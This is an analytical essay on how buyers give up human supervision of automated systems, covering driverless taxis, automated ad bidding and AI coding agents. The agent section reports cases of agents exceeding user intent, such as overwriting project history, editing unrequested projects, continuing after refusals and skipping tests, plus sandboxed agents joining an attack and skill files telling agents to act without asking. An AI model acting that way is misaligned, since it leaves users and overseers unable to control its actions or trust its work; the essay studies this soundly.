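Narayanan and Kapoor use Waymo, Cruise, Uber and Tesla to argue that safety is good for business. Waymo was careful and did best, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. Narayanan and Kapoor think the differences in safety caused the differences in commercial success, although they leave Tesla's outcome open. Four companies are a very small sample, and safety could have helped Waymo in several ways that have different implications for AI.

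Regulation's effect is clearest with permits. Cruise could not carry passengers in driverless cars in California after October 2023, so its riders there never had the chance to abandon it. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role small but helpful, but for Cruise it seems to have been decisive. The state was also punishing Cruise for not being candid, and a company with equally flawed software that had shown officials the whole video might have kept its permits.

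Money mattered as well. Argo AI, a self-driving company backed by Ford and Volkswagen, had no accident like Uber's or Cruise's, but it closed in 2022 when they stopped funding it. Waymo started in 2009, earlier than its main rivals, and its parent company, Alphabet, can afford years of losses. It secured another $5 billion in loans in September 2026. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020, almost three years after the Tempe crash and during a pandemic that had badly hurt its main business. When GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the cost of expansion. Cruise's accident had made both problems worse, because Waymo kept growing while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road.

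There is good evidence that passengers like driverless cars. In spring 2025, an average Waymo ride in San Francisco cost $20.43, against $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to the price-comparison app Obi. Waymo's business was still growing quickly. According to data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, though other changes in the market may have contributed.

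However, these passengers were choosing between a driverless car and a human driver, and may have cared more about privacy or novelty than safety. They have rarely been able to choose between two driverless companies. Riders in Austin now can, but miles driven are a poor guide to what riders prefer, because a company with enough money can put more cars on the road before anyone asks for them. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California last quarter were driven without a passenger, and that its mileage rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%.

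Riders would also struggle to compare companies' safety. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had driverless mileage it could use at the time of its study. Caution probably helped Waymo, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, but mostly by keeping the support of regulators and investors. If Tesla overtakes Waymo with a worse safety record, their argument will look much weaker.

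### What still limits driverless cars

A driverless taxi stays inside an area that the company has mapped and tested. Passengers cannot override this limit, but the company treats it as temporary. According to Hubbard, the California area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18 in a single quarter, although the service will expand into it gradually. Waymo can also tighten its limits, as it did in 2026 when it kept its cars off freeways for more than two months.

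Passengers have very little control over the car. In Waymo's early minivans, they had two driving controls, one to start the ride and one to ask the car to pull over at the next opportunity.

Waymo's cars also still rely on remote staff. When the software can't reliably determine what to do, it can send them a question, and they answer it or suggest a route while the software does the driving. In California this happened 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each.

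That ratio works only if the cars don't all need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer, and stranded cars blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Driverless metros also need human approval before a train restarts after an obstacle, but staff rarely have to give it for hundreds of trains in the same hour.

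State permits limit where companies can offer driverless rides. In California, a company needs approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without drivers and from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for rides. Texas and Florida require less, which probably helps explain why Tesla's driverless service has grown there first.

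## Automated advertising: buyers who hand over a goal and a budget

An advertiser on Google or Facebook can ask for as many sales as possible, set a daily budget, and leave software to choose who sees the ads, where they appear and how much to bid. The software can also write some of the ads. Advertisers have given this software a much broader job than a driverless car has. Its bad choices waste money but, unlike a driverless car's, rarely hurt anyone.

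Of the older cases, automated advertising comes closest to having an open-ended goal. One of Google's standard objectives is "Maximise conversion value", where a conversion is whatever the advertiser wants people to do, usually buy something. This goal has no end point, because there could always be another sale. But the software can only assemble and buy ads on one company's platforms. Unlike the marketing AI in Hendrycks's story, it has no access to the advertiser's bank accounts and cannot hire people.

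### From bids to goals

When someone searches Google for "running shoes", shops compete for ad space in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. Google multiplies each shop's bid by the chance that the person will click on its ad. A shop that bids $1.00 with a 10% chance of a click scores 0.10, and beats a rival that bids $1.50 with a 5% chance and scores 0.075. The winner pays only if the person clicks. In the simplest version of the auction, it pays just enough to beat the rival, about 75 cents.

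In manual bidding, the advertiser picks the search terms, called keywords, and sets the most it will pay for a click on each. Google runs billions of these ad auctions a day, so nobody could approve them one at a time. Even in manual bidding, then, the machine ran unattended, but the advertiser capped the price of every click.

Automated bidding removes that limit. The advertiser might set a target of $40 per sale, and the software then bases each bid on how likely the ad is to lead to a sale, according to Google's *About Target CPA bidding*. In a simple version, it would bid $2 for someone with a 5% chance of buying and 20 cents for someone with a 0.5% chance.

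Other advertisers set a target return on their spending. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey of the research, describes the usual problem as maximising an objective within a budget and a required return. If *V* is the value of the sales credited to the ads, *C* the amount spent, *B* the budget and *T* the target return, the software makes *V* as large as it can while keeping

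*C* ≤ *B* and *V* / *C* ≥ *T*

An advertiser can also leave out *T*, and the software then tries to get the most from the whole budget. *Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) described automated bidding as a "predominant tool" in online advertising.

### Performance Max and Advantage+

Google's Performance Max automates most of the remaining decisions. According to *Explaining Performance Max* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies a budget, a goal, some text and images, and hints about likely customers, which do not restrict who sees the ads. The software chooses among Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other Google services, builds an ad for each one and sets the bid. If the advertiser provides no video, the software makes one.

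Meta's Advantage+ does much the same on Facebook and Instagram. Meta released it for online shops in August 2022, after Apple's privacy changes had made it harder to follow people from an ad to a purchase. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Advantage+* that a campaign qualifies only if the advertiser lets Meta choose the audience and placements and divide the budget. Excluding even one placement disqualifies the campaign. Meta treats most of the advertiser's audience settings as suggestions, although location and minimum age remain firm limits.

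Meta wants to automate advertising further. In June 2026 it announced a set of tools that would need only context and guidance from the advertiser (Hale, 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*).

### Meeting the target with sales that would have happened anyway

A platform usually credits an ad with a sale if the customer clicked on it or saw it shortly before buying. That does not show whether the customer would have bought without the ad.

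Suppose a shop has an average order of $80 and a target return of 4, meaning $4 of sales for each $1 of advertising. A regular customer has a 48% chance of ordering today, which an ad would raise to 50%. A stranger has almost no chance, which an ad would raise to 2%. Both ads add two percentage points, so they are worth the same to the shop. But software that sets bids by the chance of a sale could offer up to $10 for the regular customer (50% × $80 ÷ 4) and only 40 cents for the stranger.

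The table shows how this could work out for a shop with a budget of $1,000 a day.

| | Ads to regular customers | Ads to strangers | Whole campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| Sales credited to the ads | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Sales that would have happened anyway | $1,800 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Extra sales | $200 | $1,800 | $2,000 |
| Reported return | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
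| Return on extra sales | 1 | 2.25 | 2 |

The campaign meets its target exactly. If the shop keeps half of each sale after paying for the goods, it appears to make $1,000 a day from advertising. But the extra sales bring in only $1,000, which is what the ads cost, so the shop makes nothing. If it stopped advertising to regular customers, it would be $100 a day better off, but the reported return would fall to 2.5 and the campaign would seem to be failing.

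The software has done what the shop asked. The trouble is that the shop wanted extra sales and set a target for credited ones.

A target can also go wrong because the platform changes how it interprets the number. Some advertisers with small budgets had set a target of $10 per sale and were paying only $5. Google announced in *Changes to target based bid strategies* that from 17 August 2026 such campaigns would move towards the stated $10 unless the advertiser lowered it. A budget of $100 a day would then buy about 10 sales instead of 20. Google said the change would make results more predictable when advertisers changed their budgets, and it provided a tool for adjusting targets beforehand. Advertisers who had thought of $10 as a ceiling and missed the notice would pay more for each sale.

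### What experiments have found

The reliable way to measure the extra sales from ads is to withhold the ads from some people or places and compare the results. In 2012 eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo's and Microsoft's search engines for searches that included its own name. The economists Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. In a combined analysis of many advertising experiments, Johnson and Lewis found that a 10% rise in visitors to a site produced only a 5–7% rise in buyers. The visitors that ads bring in are less likely to buy than those who would have come anyway, so software that targets the people most likely to buy may be choosing people who didn't need the ad.

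Automation did better in platforms' own tests. Baidu, the Chinese search company, turned off manual keyword bids for a group of advertisers and reported better results in a 2019 paper, *AiAds*. When Meta launched Advantage+ for shops, it claimed that the tool had cut the cost per purchase by 12% in 15 tests.

The largest outside comparison, Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025), is less favourable to Advantage+. It draws on 640 experiments by clients of Haus, which sells such tests, but only some compared Advantage+ directly with manual campaigns. In those comparisons, manual campaigns generated more additional revenue per advertising dollar for 58% of brands. Advantage+ returned 12% less on average, although Meta reported it as 2.4% ahead. Advantage+ led halfway through the average test but fell behind as the manual campaigns produced more delayed sales.

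Haus's strategy chief, Olivia Kory, suggested that the software may be so good at finding buyers that it reaches people who were "already going to buy", according to AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn’t Always The Advantage (But It’s Complicated)*. These people may be strangers to the brand. They are probably not mainly old customers, as they were in the shop example, because new customers made up a slightly larger share of the effect for Advantage+ than for manual campaigns.

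These results probably don't apply to a small shop. The average advertiser in the study spent $14 million a year on Meta and could afford people who were good at manual buying. The tests also came before some improvements to Meta's software.

The evidence on Performance Max is mixed. The kitchenware company Caraway divided the United States into three groups of areas to test whether the campaign should include searches for its own name. Haus' *PMAX Experiments Revealed* reports that including those searches brought in almost twice as much revenue, although Google's figures overstated the campaign's performance by 33%. That looks like the opposite of eBay's result, perhaps because a less famous brand is more likely to lose customers to rivals that advertise on its name. PPC Land's *Haus analysis reveals insights on brand terms in Google Performance Max* reports that other companies' experiments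 on the same question had varied results.

There is also good evidence that the software reaches some customers who would not otherwise have bought. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) reports a very large experiment on Meta in which the median cost of an extra customer was $43.88. That cost would have risen to $60.19 if the software had lost its data on what people did on other websites and apps.

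Meta's Incremental Attribution setting now lets advertisers ask for sales that the ads likely caused. It beat the standard setting in only 43% of Haus's tests in 2025, but outperformed it when Haus repeated the analysis in July 2026. Defining the goal better may therefore fix part of the problem without returning any decisions to people.

### How much they spend, and whether they had a choice

Meta's reported figures are the clearest evidence of adoption. In the third quarter of 2025, its most automated ad products were bringing in more than $60 billion a year, according to Marketing Dive. Meta's total ad revenue that quarter was $50.1 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Meta Platforms Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), so the automated products accounted for about 30%. By the second quarter of 2026, they were bringing in $75 billion a year and quarterly ad revenue had risen to $59.4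 billion, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI* (2026). Their share had risen only to about 32%, so most of their growth came from Meta selling more advertising overall.

Haus's clients show a similar pattern. By 2024, 93% of them had adopted Advantage+, but it received only 39% of the average brand's spending, and neither figure had changed a year later. Most brands put at least three-quarters of their money into whichever type of campaign they preferred. Up to mid-2025, then, large advertisers were making a real choice, and many preferred to keep some control.

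Comparable figures for Google are harder to find. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Responds To Comprehensive PMax Report* summarises an outside report by Mike Ryan, which found that Performance Max's share of spending peaked at just under 82% in May 2024. Ryan works for a company that manages campaigns for online retailers, so the share may be much lower among other advertisers.

A small business with an advertising budget of £5,000 can hardly employ someone to manage its bids, so it has good reason to choose automation. According to Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), more than 200,000 British firms spent over £10 billion on Google search advertising in a year. That is about £50,000 each on average, and many must spend far less.

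But the platforms have also withdrawn alternatives. Google moved users of an earlier automated product, Smart Shopping, onto Performance Max. The online marketplace Fruugo complained to the CMA that this move had "severely curtailed" its ability to understand its campaigns. It said it could see little beyond whether it was meeting its target return.

Google is moving three older search settings to AI Max, a set of tools that finds more searches to advertise on, rewrites ads and chooses the page each ad leads to. The change began in September 2026 for two of the settings, and advertisers could avoid it by turning those settings off (PPC Land, *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto-upgrade on September 1*, 2026). Google postponed the change for the third, Dynamic Search Ads, to February 2027 after advertisers asked for more time (Ervin, *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI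 Max*, 2026). All three settings were already forms of automation, and Google still sells ordinary keyword campaigns.

Meta no longer lets advertisers create campaigns of its older automated types and now uses a single campaign structure for everyone. Advertisers can still turn off parts of the automation, but in January 2025 Meta removed an option to exclude people by their interests and other details, saying that campaigns performed better without it.

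Defaults also make it hard to tell what buyers want. When Google began to match keywords with misspelled searches, about 25% of advertisers opted out, according to The Current's account of a 2024 antitrust ruling against Google. Some of the other 75% must have liked the change, but others may never have noticed it. Google later removed the opt-out, and because it had a monopoly in search, advertisers who objected had nowhere comparable to go.

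### The controls that Google gave back

Advertisers complained about Performance Max from the beginning, and Google has gradually restored some controls. They particularly wanted negative keywords, which are search terms for which an ad must not appear. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Gains Negative Keywords, Insights, Reporting To PMax & Much More* reports that Google said in early 2022 that these were coming to individual campaigns. Three years later, Akabas (2025), a Google product director, was still announcing their arrival for all advertisers. The table combines these accounts with Rijo's and with Google's *New Performance Max steering and reporting updates coming in 2026*.

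| What advertisers got in Performance Max | When |
|---|---|
| Negative keywords for a single campaign | 2025 |
| Up to 10,000 negative keywords across an account | March 2025 |
| Brand exclusions that differ by ad format, for retailers | 2025 |
| Reports by channel and by search term | 2025 |
| Rules for what generated text may say | September 2025; worldwide in February 2026 |
| Exclusion of chosen lists of customers | 2026 |

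The last of these would let the shop in the example stop paying to reach its regular customers. Meta instead reduced advertisers' control. Its older shopping campaigns let them cap the share of the budget that went to existing customers, but its new structure has no equivalent.

Some of Google's controls also require advertisers to accept more automation. Since May 2025, advertisers have had to turn on AI Max before adding a new list of excluded brands to a search campaign, according to Google's *Apply brand exclusions to Performance Max or Search campaigns*.

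Courts have done little to give advertisers more control. In the 2024 ruling, the judge criticised Google for reporting fewer of the searches that led to clicks, which made it harder for advertisers to find terms to exclude. In September 2025 the same judge declined to order the full reports restored, according to Karooya, but did require Google to disclose important changes to its auctions. Most of the restored controls therefore look like a response to customers.

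### A spending cap and an off switch

Advertisers gave up control over individual bids and much of their view of where the money went, but they still set the budget and could pause a campaign at any time. This is sensible for a single ad, because checking it would cost far more than the few cents or dollars at stake, and the advertiser bears nearly all the loss if the ad does nothing.

Small losses can add up, though, without the advertiser noticing. A spending cap limits the total, as it does in trading. But Knight Capital could see within the hour that something had gone badly wrong, while the shop in the example could lose money on its campaign for years and still receive a good report every month. The company that writes the report also sells the ads and runs the bidding software, so it earns more when a satisfied advertiser raises its budget.

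Hendrycks's prediction fits automated advertising fairly well. Instructions became vaguer and the software gained more freedom, although sellers were responsible for much of this change. Negative keywords and brand exclusions support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because customers demanded these controls even though no regulator required them.

The budget is weaker evidence for either side, because platforms ask every advertiser to set one. In its advice on the August 2026 change, Google tells advertisers to keep the budget "comfortably higher" than average daily spending so that the campaign doesn't miss profitable sales. An advertiser who follows that advice still has a cap, but on most days the target return limits spending, and that limit depends on Google's count of the sales.

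## AI agents since 2025: how much users let run without approval

Most of the evidence about how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands on the user's computer until it finishes a task.

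Claude Code users can change their level of supervision with a keystroke, so their choices are unusually good evidence of what they want. The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the figures come from Anthropic, which earns money when people use its agent more.

### Approvals, checkers and sandboxes

| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command | What limits the agent |
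|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user accepts or refuses it | The user's judgment |
| Allow rules | Commands on the user's list run at once, and the agent asks about the rest | The list |
| Auto mode | A second AI model allows or blocks it | The second model's rules |
| Bypass | It runs at once | Only outside limits, such as a sandbox |

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that this meant users couldn't start a large task and leave it running.

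Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic alternative. The agent can read files and edit the project without a check, because the user can review and undo those edits. Riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting websites, go to the checker. The checker receives the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad action. If the checker blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands decisions back to the user. Toyota's loom similarly stopped when a thread broke.

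In Anthropic's early tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change may not expect it to overwrite the project's history.

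A sandbox limits what an agent can do without a review of each action. It might confine the agent to one folder and cut off its internet access, so that a bad command can damage only what is inside. Caps on money and time don't need a supervisor either. If an agent costs $3 an hour to run, a $30 cap ends the job after ten hours, even if nobody is watching. Sandboxes can fail, however. In July 2026 about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the independent evaluator METR.

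A user can let an agent act without approval and still set strict limits on it. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes a settings file that lets Claude Code edit files and run almost any command without asking, but turns on the sandbox and blocks access to the web and to folders that hold passwords and keys.

### What Claude Code's users chose

Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Manual approval was the default, so these users had chosen to turn it off. But only heavy users reach 750 sessions, and they may have disliked approvals from the start, so experience probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

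Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, which is plausible. But the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and another 17% of interruptions came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of this is ordinary management of the work, and it is little evidence of whether users would notice a dangerous command.

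Most unsupervised stretches were short, with the median turn lasting about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to about 45 minutes over the three months to early January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived later that winter. These figures predate auto mode, which Anthropic built partly to allow longer runs.

By the summer, many users had stopped supervising individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Users who still received prompts approved 97% of them, compared with 93% in the company's earlier account. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work, so they evidently had opinions about what it should do, though rarely about individual commands.

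On 14 August Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already set a different default. As with Google's advertising defaults, usage figures since then are weaker evidence of preference because some people never change a setting.

### How well people check commands

Anthropic justified the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

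This result matters to buyers because supervision is worth its cost only if it prevents enough errors. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, each approval takes five seconds and the user's time costs $50 an hour. Approving 100,000 commands would take about 139 hours and cost about $6,900. A user who did as well as the testers would stop about 1.4 of the ten dangerous commands, at a cost of about $5,100 for each one stopped.

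Adding a person to the checker looks much worse. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the checker would have allowed. At that rate, stopping each extra dangerous command would cost about $120,000 in approval time, so a user who cares a lot about safety could still reasonably stop reading prompts.

The testers may have been less careful than real developers, though, because a bad command in the test environment could not destroy anything of theirs. They knew someone was evaluating them but not that the test was about approvals. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

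Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the manual sessions may have involved riskier work.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence for one part of the argument that Mitchell and colleagues made in August, that repeated approvals wear out the person giving them. Their paper has no usage data and relies mainly on research into earlier automation and other AI tools. One of their proposals is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether its supervisor catches them, which is close to what Anthropic did in its test.

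Their claim that supervisors lose skill over months or years is harder to test. Anthropic's experiment measured attention within a session. The closest evidence is a medical study cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). After clinics introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, doctors' detection rate without the AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

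Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a company trains its agent on users' approvals, tired users could teach it to write plans that are easy to accept. They present this as a risk, not an observed effect. They doubt better explanations would solve the problem, because a supervisor who has stopped reading prompts probably won't read the explanations either.

### Fewer approvals, and sometimes fewer limits

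Users have clearly chosen fewer approvals, but the evidence on how much they limit what agents can do without approval is mixed. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval. Such a rule can be narrow, such as one that allows only a program that tidies up code. But many users had allowed any Python program, which could delete files or send them to a stranger.

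Anthropic reports that 5% of users had rules allowing every command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. Either way, between about a quarter and a half of active users had an allow list that limited very little, perhaps without realising it. Auto mode ignores these broad rules and sends the commands to the checker, so users who switch to it no longer approve commands themselves, but there is again a limit on what can run.

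The bypass figures are harder to interpret because Anthropic's data does not show how many users followed its advice to skip permissions only in an isolated environment. A user who bypasses every prompt inside a good sandbox is still using bounded automation, while a user who does so on a computer that holds company passwords has given up both approvals and limits.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence, drawn from interviews with 18 software practitioners and a subsequent survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 40.2% let agents run with little monitoring and 50.5% set limits in advance (respondents could choose both). Most were more willing to grant permission when the agent was working in an isolated environment (82.2%) or had clearly bounded access (81.3%). But 61.7% would never give an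 agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full control of the computer.

More than half also wanted finer controls over what an agent could access. One respondent wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid having to watch them constantly. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast well, because such limits make it easier to give up supervision. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and social media. Nearly half of the respondents said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment, though the two groups were different.

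People may also be bad at writing limits for agents. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance stopped fewer unwanted actions than either human approval or an automatic reviewer. Participants had set most rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and they often approved the unwanted action when asked.

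Even a well-enforced boundary may not match what the user intended. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, then saw it continue a different way and couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

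An agent's instructions can also change how much supervision it gets. For example, a skill is a reusable file of instructions that an agent loads when the file seems relevant to a task. A skill for publishing a new version of a program might include an instruction to proceed without asking for confirmation.

In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) studied 1.53 million English skills from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They searched for phrases such as "without asking", labelled 2,097 passages by hand with help from an AI model, and trained software to classify the rest. They found at least one instruction that loosened human oversight in 5.8% of the skills, and at least one that tightened it in 16.9%.

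About 70% of the instructions that loosened oversight applied in all circumstances. Many were harmless conveniences, such as answering "yes" in advance to an installation program. But loosening was more common where the agent had more power. Among skills with similar amounts of text about oversight, those that ran shell commands, installed software or used administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of loosening oversight. Skills that changed a project's shared history were an exception, with about twice the odds of tightening it.

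Most people who use skills that loosen oversight probably did not make that choice themselves. A few authors made it for a large number of users, many of whom may never have read the instruction. Sanko and Tian grouped near-identical skills into families and found that 2.4% of the families with loosening instructions accounted for half of all copies of such skills. When people edited a copy, they left the oversight instructions unchanged 93.4% of the time.

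The study measured the files' contents, not how agents behave. Its search missed an estimated two-thirds of the loosening instructions and an even larger share of the tightening ones, so the true totals are probably higher.

A skill can remove a safeguard that exists only as a written instruction, but it cannot directly switch off a limit that the software enforces. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings cannot put a user into auto mode or bypass mode, which protects people who download someone else's project. An agent following a skill may still get around some checks, for instance by adding an option that makes another program skip its tests.

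### Companies and their developers

A developer who approves an agent's commands at work spends time on every prompt, while the employer bears most of the loss if the agent deletes a customer database. So the developer has more reason than the employer to drop the approvals. Still, 30.8% of Salerno's respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Companies can also set their own rules. In Claude Code, administrators can choose a default, turn off auto mode or ban particular actions.

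In 2025 companies kept fairly tight control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people working on 86 agent systems in regular or trial use, along with interviews with 20 teams. It found that 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Two-thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, so most of these companies were not under the time pressure that made traders give up approvals.

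But these teams reported reliability as their biggest difficulty, so they may have kept people involved only because the agents could not yet work alone. The sample also leaned towards the researchers' professional networks.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports similar caution at twelve companies. On its scale from 0 to 5, the most advanced use in production was at level 1 in seven companies, level 2 in four and level 3 in one. The level 2 companies gave agents bounded tasks, such as writing documentation or analysing faults, and checked the results with human review, tests or other safeguards.

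Some companies run agents without supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that agents built on six business platforms often start when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish the task with no person involved. For many business products, public information did not show whether customers could monitor individual runs.

Anthropic's February study also covered businesses that build their own agents on its models. Of almost a million sampled actions, 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Human involvement was less common in the most complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest (87%). An AI model classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the real shares are probably lower. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which helps explain why customers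 might accept less supervision.

More recent examples come from satisfied customers chosen by Anthropic. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. The payroll company Gusto adopted it because engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether to avoid constant prompts. Auto mode gave Gusto less supervision than manual approval but more than it would have had if engineers bypassed the checks. The checker has blocked something in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

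Large organisations have moved more slowly, partly because Anthropic left auto mode optional for them in August so that administrators could review it. Some employees may not know what their company allows. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) studied eleven teams at one software organisation. In one questionnaire, 32 of 33 respondents said their agents could edit files, run commands or take similar actions. In a separate group of ten, one person said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it could not act and four were unsure. Ten people are far too few to estimate a rate, but it is a little worrying that "unsure" was the most common answer.

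### Whether anyone reviews the work afterwards

Skipping approvals is much less risky if someone checks the finished work before using it. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code changes in the morning. Anthropic's usage data would show that the agent ran unattended but might not include the morning review.

Many users seem to review an agent's work afterward. Of the 115 people in Salerno's survey, 73.9% said they manually reviewed an agent's changes. But this review comes too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a file or sent a password to someone. Time pressure can also lead people to skip it. One interviewee said that with a three-hour deadline, they would read none of the code and release it once it seemed to work.

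Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code for public projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. By the end, they also asked for revisions half as often and left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over roughly the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

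Fewer comments could mean less attention from reviewers or fewer mistakes by the agents. The agents' makers updated them during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the code improved. Comments are also a rough measure of attention because they were short from the beginning, with a median of 11 words according to *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a later analysis of the same data.

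None of these studies linked users' permission settings to whether they later reviewed the agent's changes. The quarter of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode could therefore have come from both engineers who read every change before releasing it and people who read none.

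## What the cases share, where they differ, and how far they apply to AI

Cars take up two rows in this table because owners who use driver assistance and companies that run driverless taxis face different losses.

| Case | Does someone still watch? | Main limits on the machine | Who set them | Who bore the losses | What buyers did when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, two pilots | Pilots can overrule the autopilot | Regulators | Airlines, crews, passengers | Dropped the flight engineer; some private owners dropped the second pilot |
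| Industrial robots | Not in normal running | Fences, or caps on force and speed | Some factories, then regulators | Workers, robot makers, factories | Left robots unattended; most chose fast robots over cobots |
| Algorithmic trading | Staff watch the whole system | Order size, price, exposure | Firms, exchanges, regulators | Mostly the firm, partly other investors | Dropped approval of each order; many avoided checks that slowed them |
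| Elevators | No | Shaft, door contacts, brakes | Makers, building codes | Owners, passengers | Removed operators |
| Telephone exchanges | No | Can only connect calls | Makers | Callers, slightly | Removed operators over about 60 years |
| Driverless metros | Control room | Track, platform doors | Operators, regulators | Operators, passengers | Often chose them for new lines, rarely converted old ones |
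| Mine trucks | Control room | Private roads, exclusion zones | Mines, under safety law | Mostly the mine | Removed drivers; some are loosening the zones |
| Cars with driver assistance | Yes, the driver | Attention checks | Carmakers, regulators | Drivers, other road users, sometimes the maker | Bought it, then watched the road less |
| Driverless taxis | Remote staff answer questions | Mapped area | Companies, state permits | Companies, other road users | Companies removed drivers; passengers paid extra to ride |
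| Automated advertising | No | Budget, excluded searches | Advertisers, platforms | Advertisers | Gave up control of bids; asked for some other controls back |
| AI coding agents | Often not each action | Blocked commands, sandboxes | Users, employers, developers | Users, employers, their customers | Many dropped approvals; some dropped limits too |

Only airliners and cars with driver assistance still have someone watching each machine the whole time. Airlines aren't allowed to drop their pilots, and car owners can't yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere. In the other cases, buyers either gave up continuous supervision or had a few people supervise many machines. They generally kept limits that caused them little trouble, such as an elevator's door contacts, but tried to avoid those that slowed the machine down.

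### A rule for removing the supervisor

The buyer's calculation has so far counted wages and delay together as *w*. It helps to separate them because they can differ enormously. At a trading firm, approving an order might cost less than a cent in wages but lose a $50 trade. If *w* covers only the supervisor's wage per task, and *g* is the value of not having to wait for the supervisor, removal pays when

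*w* + *g* > *s* × *p* × *L*

As before, *p* is the net number of errors per task that the supervisor prevents, *L* is the loss from one error, and *s* is the buyer's share of that loss.

The next table applies the rule to an elevator operator and an airline's second pilot. All the figures are illustrative.

| | One elevator trip | One six-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| Wage saved (*w*) | $0.40 | $1,800 |
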